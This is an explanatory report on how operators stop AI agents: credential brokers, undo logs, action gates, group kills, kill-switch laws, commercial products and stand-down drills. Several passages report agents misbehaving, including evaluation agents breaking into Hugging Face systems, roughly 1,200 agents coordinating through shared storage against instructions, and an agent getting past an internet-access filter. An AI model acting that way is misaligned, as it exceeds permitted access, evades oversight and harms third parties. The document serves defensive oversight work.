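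It is better if the agent never holds the credentials. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a trusted broker that alone holds the credentials the tools need. The agent sends the broker a request, and the broker adds the credentials. After a kill, the operator only has to block that agent's access to the broker, because there are no other copies of the credentials to find.

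Cutting network access needs no outside help, and it prevents surviving local programs from sending messages or calling remote services. They can still delete local files, and the cut doesn't affect jobs and machines already running elsewhere. Many firewalls let existing connections continue after a rule change, so the operator has to close those too. The cut should apply only to the agent's processes. If it takes the whole machine offline, the supervisor can't send the calls that cancel the agent's remote work.

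These steps should run in an order that prevents new work from starting while the clean-up is going on:

```
AFTER THE KILL
  cut the agent's network access, if anything local survived
  revoke the agent's credentials, using the operator's own key
  delete its timed tasks
  cancel its scheduler jobs and background requests by number
  delete the cloud machines that carry its label
  repair or offset the effects that remain
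```

### Compensating transactions

The repair may be automatic for data in a single database. A database transaction is a set of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the supervisor kills an agent halfway through a transaction, the database detects the lost connection and discards the unfinished changes.

No single database can undo an agent's work across several companies. Suppose an agent reserves a hotel room and charges a card, but the supervisor kills it before it sends the guest a confirmation. The operator then has to refund the card and cancel the booking. These are called compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset the old ones.

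```
CLEAN UP, from the killed agent's log, newest action first
  ask the service whether the action took effect
  if it did:        run the compensating action and record that
  if it did not:    do nothing
  if it is unclear: report the action to a person
```

The program should undo the newest action first because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the agent opened an account and then paid for something from it, closing the account first could make the refund impossible. The program records each compensation so that it won't refund the guest twice if it crashes and restarts. The log must be somewhere the agent can't edit and, like a saved transcript, should record each action before the action runs. The operator shouldn't give the job of undoing these actions to the agent that misbehaved.

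Compensation rarely restores the original situation. A refund can take days, a hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a seller may have already shipped the goods. Some actions have no compensation. An operator can change a password that an agent has published, but if the agent publishes a customer's medical history, the operator can't make readers forget it. How much an agent does before it is stopped therefore matters a lot.

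### How many actions come before the stop?

Suppose `N` agents each take one action every `s` seconds, so that together they take `N / s` actions per second. They continue while somebody or something detects the problem, while somebody decides what to do, and until the kill takes effect:

```
actions before the stop = (N / s) × (detection + decision + kill time)
```

Sixteen agents that each act every 5 seconds take 3.2 actions per second in total. If a person needs a minute to notice the problem and decide what to do, the agents take 192 actions in that time.

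| Detection and decision | Kill time | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s, by a person | 0.1 s | 192 |
| 60 s, by a person | 8 s | 218 |
| 0.1 s, by a rule | 0.1 s | 0.6 |
| 0.1 s, by a rule | 8 s | 26 |
| 8 hours, overnight | 0.1 s | 92,160 |

The eight-second kill time is roughly how long the agents in one of Metere's tests kept running after they lost their coordinators. Cutting it to a tenth of a second prevents 25 of 218 actions when a person is in charge, and nearly all of them under an automatic rule. An engineer who wants a faster stop should therefore find out which of the three delays is longest before trying to shorten the kill time.

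The operator can freeze the agents as soon as something looks wrong, then take as long as necessary to decide whether to kill them. If the minute consists of 20 seconds to notice the problem and 40 to decide, freezing the agents after 20 seconds reduces the count from 192 to 64.

The formula counts actions, which differ greatly in what they do. If one action in 50 is harmful, 192 actions include about four harmful ones. But a single action can start a script that deletes thousands of files, and the script runs at its own speed while the agent waits.

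An incident in July 2026 shows how long detection can take. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents in the test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. By then the intrusion was over, though agents were still active in OpenAI's own network. After a delay that long, it would have made no difference whether the kill took a tenth of a second or a minute.

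People can also decide not to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the people who responded traced it to agents in an evaluation of the same kind. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Even an instant detector would not have helped on 27 June, because people saw the alert and left the agents running.

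### Gates that check an action before it runs

A gate is a program that receives each action an agent requests and allows or refuses it before it takes effect. For the actions it covers, how quickly someone detects a problem hardly matters, because a refused action does no harm. A gate can also limit the total number of actions. If it allows each of 16 agents two payments before a person has to renew the permission, the agents can make at most 32 payments, even if nobody checks on them until morning.

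Enclawed's launch gate is an example. As Metere describes it, the gate checks a command to start a cluster job in four steps:

1. It splits the line into separate commands and removes wrappers such as `nice` and `timeout`, which only change how another program runs.
2. It reads any script that the command would run, to find launches inside it.
3. It works out which program the job would start, with how many processes, on how many machines and for how long.
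4. It compares all this with the site's policy and allows or refuses the command, without ever editing it.

The gate refuses a command if an unresolved variable hides part of what it would launch, or if the command changes the folders in which the system looks for programs. Reading commands correctly is still hard. While writing the rules for remote commands, Metere noticed that with `cd /tmp && sbatch job.sh`, the gate would read one file named `job.sh` and the scheduler would run another. The gate now refuses a script given by a relative path after a change of folder.

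In Metere's tests, the gate refused all 24 planted launches and allowed the 108 legitimate ones. With no failures in 24 launches, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, by the usual 95% limit. The 24 launches also came from the same two planted orders, so they are less informative than 24 different attacks would be. One agent repeated a forbidden request after the gate had refused it, and the gate refused it again.

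#### Permitted work can still be wrong

Only five of the 16 agents in Metere's final main run got the pressure right, although the gate had worked as intended. One reported 2,606 instead of 1.395 because it had added up the values in its simulation log rather than averaging them. Another reported zero because its search pattern matched no line in the log. All the launches behind these results were within the policy, and the wrong numbers were in the expected format.

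Metere doesn't claim that the gate prevents this. The gate checks which program runs and at what size, but not the input file, the program's parameters or the agent's report. An agent that shares an account with a running job can also change the files the job reads. For calculations with serious consequences, Metere advises sites to fix the inputs themselves, run the job under an account the agent can't use, recompute each result from the simulation's own output, and independently verify any number used in a decision.

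#### Approvals that an agent can spend only once

The launch gate judges most commands one at a time, so it can miss mistakes that depend on what happened before, such as using one approval for two deployments. Gu and Zhu propose a gate that tracks earlier events with a Petri net, a diagram of places that hold marks and transitions that add or remove them. When a person approves a software release, a mark goes into the place "approved", and each deployment takes one out. If the place is empty, the gate refuses the deployment, however the agent words its request.

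The number of deployments therefore never exceeds the number of approvals plus any marks present at the start. A yes-or-no "approved" entry doesn't guarantee this, because an agent could reuse it. A mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the software that the person approved, which prevents the agent from using the approval for a different version. If the gate stores the marks outside the agent's process, they survive a kill, and a restarted agent can't use the same approval twice.

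The gate allows a request only if it names a known action, a separate validator accepts its details, the necessary marks are present, and a table that Gu and Zhu compute in advance permits the action at that point. The table forbids an action if, after it, events outside the gate's control could lead to a forbidden state or the task could no longer be finished.

Gu and Zhu prove that this keeps the running system safe whatever the agent requests, under four assumptions. For each one they describe what can happen if it fails:

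| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The net starts out in agreement with reality | It begins with an approval that no person gave |
| Every step updates the net correctly | The gate mistakes deletion of the production database for deletion of a test copy |
| The list of forbidden states is complete | It leaves out the states in which a credential has leaked |
| No consequential action bypasses the gate, and it receives every outside event | The agent calls the deployment service from a shell, or an emergency freezes releases and nobody tells the gate |

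Gu and Zhu expect most errors in the part that translates an agent's text into an action, which falls under the second assumption. The last assumption is also hard to meet, because a sandbox and a credential broker can keep an agent from bypassing the gate but can't ensure that news of an emergency reaches the gate in time. If the news is a minute late, the gate may allow releases during that minute. They suggest that the gate check for a freeze before it admits each release.

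The proof covers the order and number of actions, not their content, so a patch with a hidden back door passes if the tests succeed and a person approves it. The evidence is mathematical, with a release agent as the worked example, and does not show how often real software would satisfy the assumptions.

#### What refusals cost

A refused agent usually tries again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that refusing an action that is harmless in itself can reduce the number of calls. Suppose half of an agent's requests are to open the production settings, which is safe, and the other half are to finish the job directly. Once it has opened the settings, 90% of its requests are for a forbidden change. If the gate lets the agent open the settings, the expected number of refusals is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 4.5. If the gate refuses requests to open them, the expected number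 is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

If the chance of a forbidden request is 20%, the first figure falls to 0.125, and letting the agent in is better. The operator has to estimate these probabilities, but a wrong estimate only wastes model calls, because the stricter gate never allows anything that the original one forbids. The calculation also assumes that the agent chooses with the same probabilities after every refusal. A real agent might give up or repeat the refused request indefinitely.

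### Keeping a step that can still be refused

Some actions continue without the agent once it has started them. In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent starts a software rollout, and the deployment system completes it. Killing the agent in between does not stop the rollout. Even if an emergency freeze on all releases begins in the meantime, the new software still goes live.

Gu and Zhu calculated which actions a gate could safely allow in this situation. If a rollout goes live by itself once started, the only safe gate is one that never lets a rollout start, because a freeze might begin partway through. They solved this by splitting the rollout into two steps, one that prepares the new version and one that publishes it. The gate can refuse the second step during a freeze, and the release then waits or the operator discards it.

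The same idea helps with emails and payments. Suppose every email that an agent sends waits in an outbox, and the supervisor empties the outbox when it kills the agent. An email escapes only if it leaves the outbox before the stop:

```
emails that escape = rate × (delay before the stop − holding time)
                     or 0, if the holding time is longer
```

If the 16 agents in the earlier example were sending a combined 3.2 emails per second and the stop came after 60 seconds, all 192 emails would go out if there were no outbox. With an outbox that held each email for 30 seconds, 96 would go out. With a 90-second hold, none would, but every legitimate email would arrive a minute and a half late. The operator can choose the holding time by measuring how long a stop takes in practice, including the time a person needs to notice the problem.

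### Stopping a group

When a supervisor kills one agent, others may continue its work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the July 2026 incident, although each was supposed to work alone, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents could "pick up where others left off", so a discovery would have remained available to the others after the agent that made it was killed.

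OpenAI had started the agents as separate runs on different tasks, so an operator would not have found the group by looking at a process tree or a list of delegated tasks. The agents were connected through shared storage where they could all leave messages. To stop such a group, an operator has to stop every agent that can read what the others have written, and may also need to close the shared storage.

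The alternative is to stop more agents than necessary. According to METR, the evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the exchange. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation's active runs on 19 July. It later quarantined the weights of the model that had driven most of the activity, which prevents anyone from starting another agent with that model.

Revoking credentials alone was not enough. After an earlier breach, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and took the affected service offline. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again on 8 July. The old credentials no longer worked, but the new agents could run the same model and had similar tasks.

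#### One at a time or all at once

The number of agents matters more than it might seem if a supervisor kills them in turn. Suppose each kill takes `k` seconds. The first agent runs for `k` seconds after the order, the second for `2k`, and the last for `N × k`. Adding up the actions of all of them gives:

```
actions during the stop = k × N × (N + 1) / (2 × s)
```

| Agents | One at a time | All at once |
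|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 | 6 |
| 700 | 98,140 | 280 |

The table assumes two seconds per kill and one action per agent every five seconds. With 700 agents killed one at a time, the last kill comes more than 23 minutes after the order. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of actions they take after the order if the kills are sequential, but only doubles it if they are simultaneous.

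Stopping every agent also gets harder as the number of agents grows. If each stop independently has a 99% chance of working, an operator who tries to stop 700 agents should expect seven to keep running, and has a 0.09% chance of stopping them all. Even one agent left running could matter if it can read the notes of the other 699.

Both problems are smaller if the agents share something the operator can withdraw in one step, such as the virtual machine they run in, the broker that holds their credentials, or the API key they use to reach the model. Withdrawing the API key prevents new requests to the model under that key, but scripts already running will continue. A test of the stop should therefore cover agents that work as a team and check that they have lost their access and stopped acting, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*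 recommends.

### What a stop costs

The most obvious problem is lost work. How much is lost depends on what the agent has saved and what else fails with it. Killing one process of a parallel simulation ends the whole job. If a job on 16 processor cores saves its state every hour, a kill at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or eight core-hours. Separate agents don't depend on each other in this way, but a launcher can be set to end every process when one fails. When Enclawed killed one of Metere's 16 agents, the others carried on only because Metere had turned that setting off.

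Pausing processes loses much less than killing them. When Metere paused all the processes of a simulation for some seconds, the simulation resumed and finished normally. But some parallel software treats a process that doesn't respond as failed, and in that case Metere advises killing the job and restarting it from saved data.

A paused agent can also block other programs in a way that a killed one doesn't. If the supervisor freezes an agent in the middle of a database transaction, the connection stays open and the database keeps the affected records locked, so other programs may have to wait until the agent resumes. If the supervisor kills the agent instead, the connection closes, the database discards the unfinished changes, and the other programs continue. A long pause may therefore be worse than a kill for an agent that writes to a shared database.

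Other people may depend on something the agent started. A colleague's tests might use the agent's database, and killing the process tree also stops the database. An operator can avoid this by moving long-running services out of the agent's control group and giving them their own supervisor. Killing the agent then leaves those services running, even when the operator wants them stopped too.

Operators face a similar choice with credentials, which programs can share or hold separately. If five programs share a key, revoking it to stop one agent breaks the other four. Giving each program its own key lets an operator cut off the agent with very little disruption.

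An operator can compare these costs with the harm a stop would prevent. If stopping a harmless agent costs `C` and stopping a harmful one prevents harm of size `H`, stopping is worthwhile on average when the probability of harm exceeds roughly `C / H`. The next table assumes `H` is $10,000.

| Response | Assumed cost if the agent was harmless | Worthwhile above this probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
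| Pause the agent | $5 | 0.05% |
| Kill it and lose its work | $200 | 2% |
| Revoke a key that other services share | $2,000 | 20% |

`H` counts only harm that the stop can still prevent. If the agent has already sent the emails, the case for killing it depends on what it might do next. The responses also prevent different things, since pausing an agent leaves its cloud machines running, while revoking its key may stop them. But the large difference between the first and last rows suggests pausing an agent on slight suspicion and investigating before taking the more disruptive steps. It also suggests making those steps less disruptive beforehand, with frequent saves and a separate key for each agent, so that an operator who is only 5% sure of a problem can justify acting.

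## Who may stop an agent, and what do laws and products provide?

Someone must have the right to make the decision that a supervisor carries out. On a home computer, that is normally the owner. In a company, an employee may have started the agent on a machine that the IT department manages, using a model that another company runs. A government may also have reasons for wanting the agent stopped. Each of these parties can reach different parts of the agent.

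| | Harness | Credentials | Inference server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Can kill it if it runs under the user's account | Can revoke the user's own keys | Can cancel some of the user's own requests |
| Deploying organisation | Can kill it on any machine it manages | Can revoke every key it issued | Can stop it only if it hosts the model |
| Model provider | Can kill it only if the provider hosts the agent loop | Can disable keys to its own model, but not to a customer's email or bank | Can stop one account's requests or the whole model |
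| State | Can order whoever runs it to stop it | Can order the issuer to revoke them | Can order the provider to stop it |

The deploying organisation is usually best able to stop a single agent, because it can kill both the harness and any scripts the agent left running. The provider can't see those scripts, but it is best able to act against thousands of agents at once.

Someone who can stop an agent may not have the right to. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the case of an agent built into business software, which either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might want to switch off. Suppose the agent pays suppliers and the vendor discovers a fault at night. Only the customer knows which payments can wait, so a sensible contract might let the vendor pause the agent immediately and leave the restart to the customer.

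A state usually acts through the provider. Lieu, a Democratic member of the U.S. House of Representatives, says an export control directive from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 led Anthropic's two most powerful models to go offline. The government had concluded that the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Lieu regards the directive as a blunt trade instrument that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

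Nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights the public can download. A 2024 California bill allowed for this by limiting its shutdown requirement to models that companies directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Misuse of the switch

An attacker who steals an administrator's account could use the switch to stop every agent in a company. If some of those agents look for fraud, stopping them may be the attacker's only goal. An administrator can also stop the wrong agent by mistake, or a colleague's agent during a quarrel.

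In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that a government is very unlikely to use a kill-switch power in time and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet the required standard and then stop improving. His point about timing is plausible, since a government will often learn of an incident later than the company does. But it is a much stronger argument against relying on government orders than against requiring companies to have their own switch.

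An obvious safeguard is to require two people to approve a stop, but this makes the switch less reliable. Suppose three people hold the right to use it, and each has an independent 90% chance of being reachable within five minutes:

```
at least one reachable:  1 − 0.1³              = 99.9%
at least two reachable:  0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%
```

Requiring two approvals makes the stop fail 28 times as often. An organisation can instead let any one approver pause an agent, and require two to restart it or change the supervisor's rules. A malicious pause would last until two people had reviewed it, which may lose a night's work, but the attacker couldn't restart an agent or change the rules alone. The organisation can also limit each approver to certain agents, so that one stolen account can't stop them all.

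A log of stop orders discourages misuse and helps correct mistakes. It should record who gave each order, which agent it was for, why, and when the agent's last process ended. Neither the agent nor the person who gave the order should be able to edit the log.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, the European Union has a stop requirement that does not yet apply, and the American measures are either proposals or preparations for proposals.

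| Measure | Status | Who must be able to stop what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with a delayed start | The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it |
| AI Kill Switch Act, U.S. House | In committee | Large companies must be able to stop their most expensive AI systems, for everyone or for one account |
| AI Emergency Button Act, U.S. Senate | Fast-track blocked in September | Companies selling advanced models must be able to shut them down |
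| California's executive order | In force, but directed at state agencies | Nobody yet |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but usually not coding agents. Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

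A process-level supervisor that gives the operator a kill command would probably count as a "similar procedure" under Article 14. One that acted only on its own time limits would not, because a person has to be able to interrupt the system. The "safe state" is harder to achieve. If an agent has rejected 40 of 100 job applicants when the operator kills it, the process ends, but those 40 people may already have received letters. The supplier could hold the letters until a person releases the whole batch. Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand the system's limits and disregard its output, and a kill command helps with neither.

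These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses. An amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

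Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

A supervisor on a customer's computer can't do any of this to the provider's model. The provider could use process-level supervisors on its own machines to kill the inference servers, but it would need a control where requests arrive to suspend one account. A company that sells agents built on somebody else's model can kill its agents and block its users, but it can't shut down the model. The bill doesn't specify whether ending its own use of the model would be enough.

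After a "covered incident", the department could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records, and the department would check that the company had carried out the order.

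A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first review ended, although the company could also go to court.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose about two weeks' revenue for each day of defiance. But a company that earned $100 million a day could lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down, so the bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court order.

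The bill might not apply to a repeat of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the red-teaming exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's systems were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" this way, and it may not cover a model that nobody outside the company can use.

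On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse.

#### The Senate bill

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

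Paul's example shows why it matters whether the agent or the model is stopped. Killing one hospital's agent affects that hospital, but shutting down the model behind it could remove the same check from every hospital that uses it. The House bill tells the department to consider requiring a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. As Kennedy describes the Senate bill, it puts the duty on the model's seller, so a customer's process-level supervisor would not satisfy it.

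Another proposal is closer to process-level supervision. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two House members announced a Stop Rogue AI Act in September. The act would request guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on finding, tracking and controlling agents. The guidelines would be for organisations that run agents and so can kill a harness.

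#### California

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that told state officials to convene experts and recommend changes to the law. The order does not itself require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. One idea the experts had to consider was having an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

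Recommendations released in November would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and would let the state order a shutdown if a company refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Process-level supervisors could be part of that demonstration, but the provider would have to install them on every server that runs the model.

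UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, lists several limits on the state's power to order a shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The proposal is not binding unless the legislature passes it, and legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

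### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

Companies can already buy products that stop agents. CrowdStrike, an American security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors the agents inside an organisation. When an authorised administrator triggers the stop, the product prevents the agent from restarting on the affected machine or group of machines, blocks it from the company's network, and records each action in an audit trail.

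TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that the product stops agents at the gateway first and will "soon" be able to terminate them on the machine itself. A gateway is a program that forwards agents' requests to models and tools and can refuse them. Stopping an agent there doesn't end scripts that are already running, and it doesn't affect agents whose requests take another route. When termination on the machine arrives, a buyer should check that it kills the whole process tree. The block on restarting is also useful, because a scheduled task can otherwise restart a killed agent.

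The advantage of CrowdStrike's product is that a security team can stop agents that other people started, all from one place. Any administrator could already kill an agent's processes, so George Kurtz, the company's chief executive, exaggerated when he told CNBC that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do" (quoted in The Indian Express). The launch coverage in TechRadar and The Indian Express includes no measurements of how quickly the stop works or how often it succeeds.

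Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, has a different objection. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Parnes says the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterwards what it did. Some simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents, five of them harmful, and its monitoring catches four of the five but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

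```
harmful agents flagged:    4
harmless agents flagged:   4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
share of flags correct:    4 / 54 ≈ 7%
```

If the security team kills every flagged agent, it stops about 50 harmless ones. If one investigator first spends ten minutes on each, the work takes nine hours. Either way, one harmful agent goes unnoticed. Wrong flags matter even more when the switch is automatic. TechRadar mentions a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent when its security score falls below a set level, so a wrong score can stop an agent without anyone looking at it.

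Two security specialists interviewed by IT Brew recommend giving each agent its own identity, and one of them would keep it separate from that of the person who launched the agent. Investigators can then trace a suspicious request to one agent, whereas a request from a shared account might have come from any of twenty. IT Brew also reports a suggestion to use expiring credentials, so that an agent nobody has noticed can't keep its access forever.

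### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire recommends a team test called a stand-down drill, which agents would have to pass before organisations gave them access to their systems. To pass, the agents must lose their access and stop acting, so an acknowledgement from the model is not enough.

The organisation can run the first drill on a copy of its systems, with harmless tasks and test credentials. At least one member of the team should be a scripted program that ignores every message, so that the drill tests the enforced stop even if all the models happen to comply. A thorough drill would check the following:

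| What to check | Test | The drill fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Call the staff on duty without warning | Nobody entitled to order the stop answers in the agreed time |
| Identification | Tell them only the symptom, such as odd requests to a database | They miss a member of the team |
| Activity | Watch processes and network traffic from outside | Anything the team started is still acting |
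| Access | Try the agents' credentials from another machine | Any service accepts them |
| Shared work | Leave an unfinished task where other agents can read it | Another agent picks it up |
| Return | Restart the machines and wait for the next timed tasks | An agent starts again |
| Bystanders | Run unrelated agents nearby | They stop too |
| Record | Give the log to somebody who wasn't there | That person can't tell who stopped what, and when |

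The identification test addresses Parnes's objection. Without it, the organisation would measure only how fast staff can stop agents that somebody has already identified. The organisation should time each stage separately, because a forty-minute search before a two-second kill calls for better monitoring, while a long wait for someone with authority calls for a different duty roster.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

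OpenAI stopped a training run and then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the decision to 20 September. An agent in the stopped run had got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connects the pause with summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed U.S. government websites.

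The order specified which work to stop by model and activity, so nobody had to find out first which agents were misbehaving, but harmless runs stopped as well. Its wording still allowed the models to answer without tools, much as killing a harness leaves the inference server running.

An order of this size is harder to check than a drill with a known team. The company needs a list of every run in every department, and each department has to understand "tool use" the same way. A researcher might not count a program that runs the model's code during grading as a tool, which may be why OpenAI asked for a broad definition. If every run depended on a lease from a central program, the company could enforce the order by refusing to renew the leases. Otherwise it has to rely on managers to pass the order on and staff to carry it out.

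OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.
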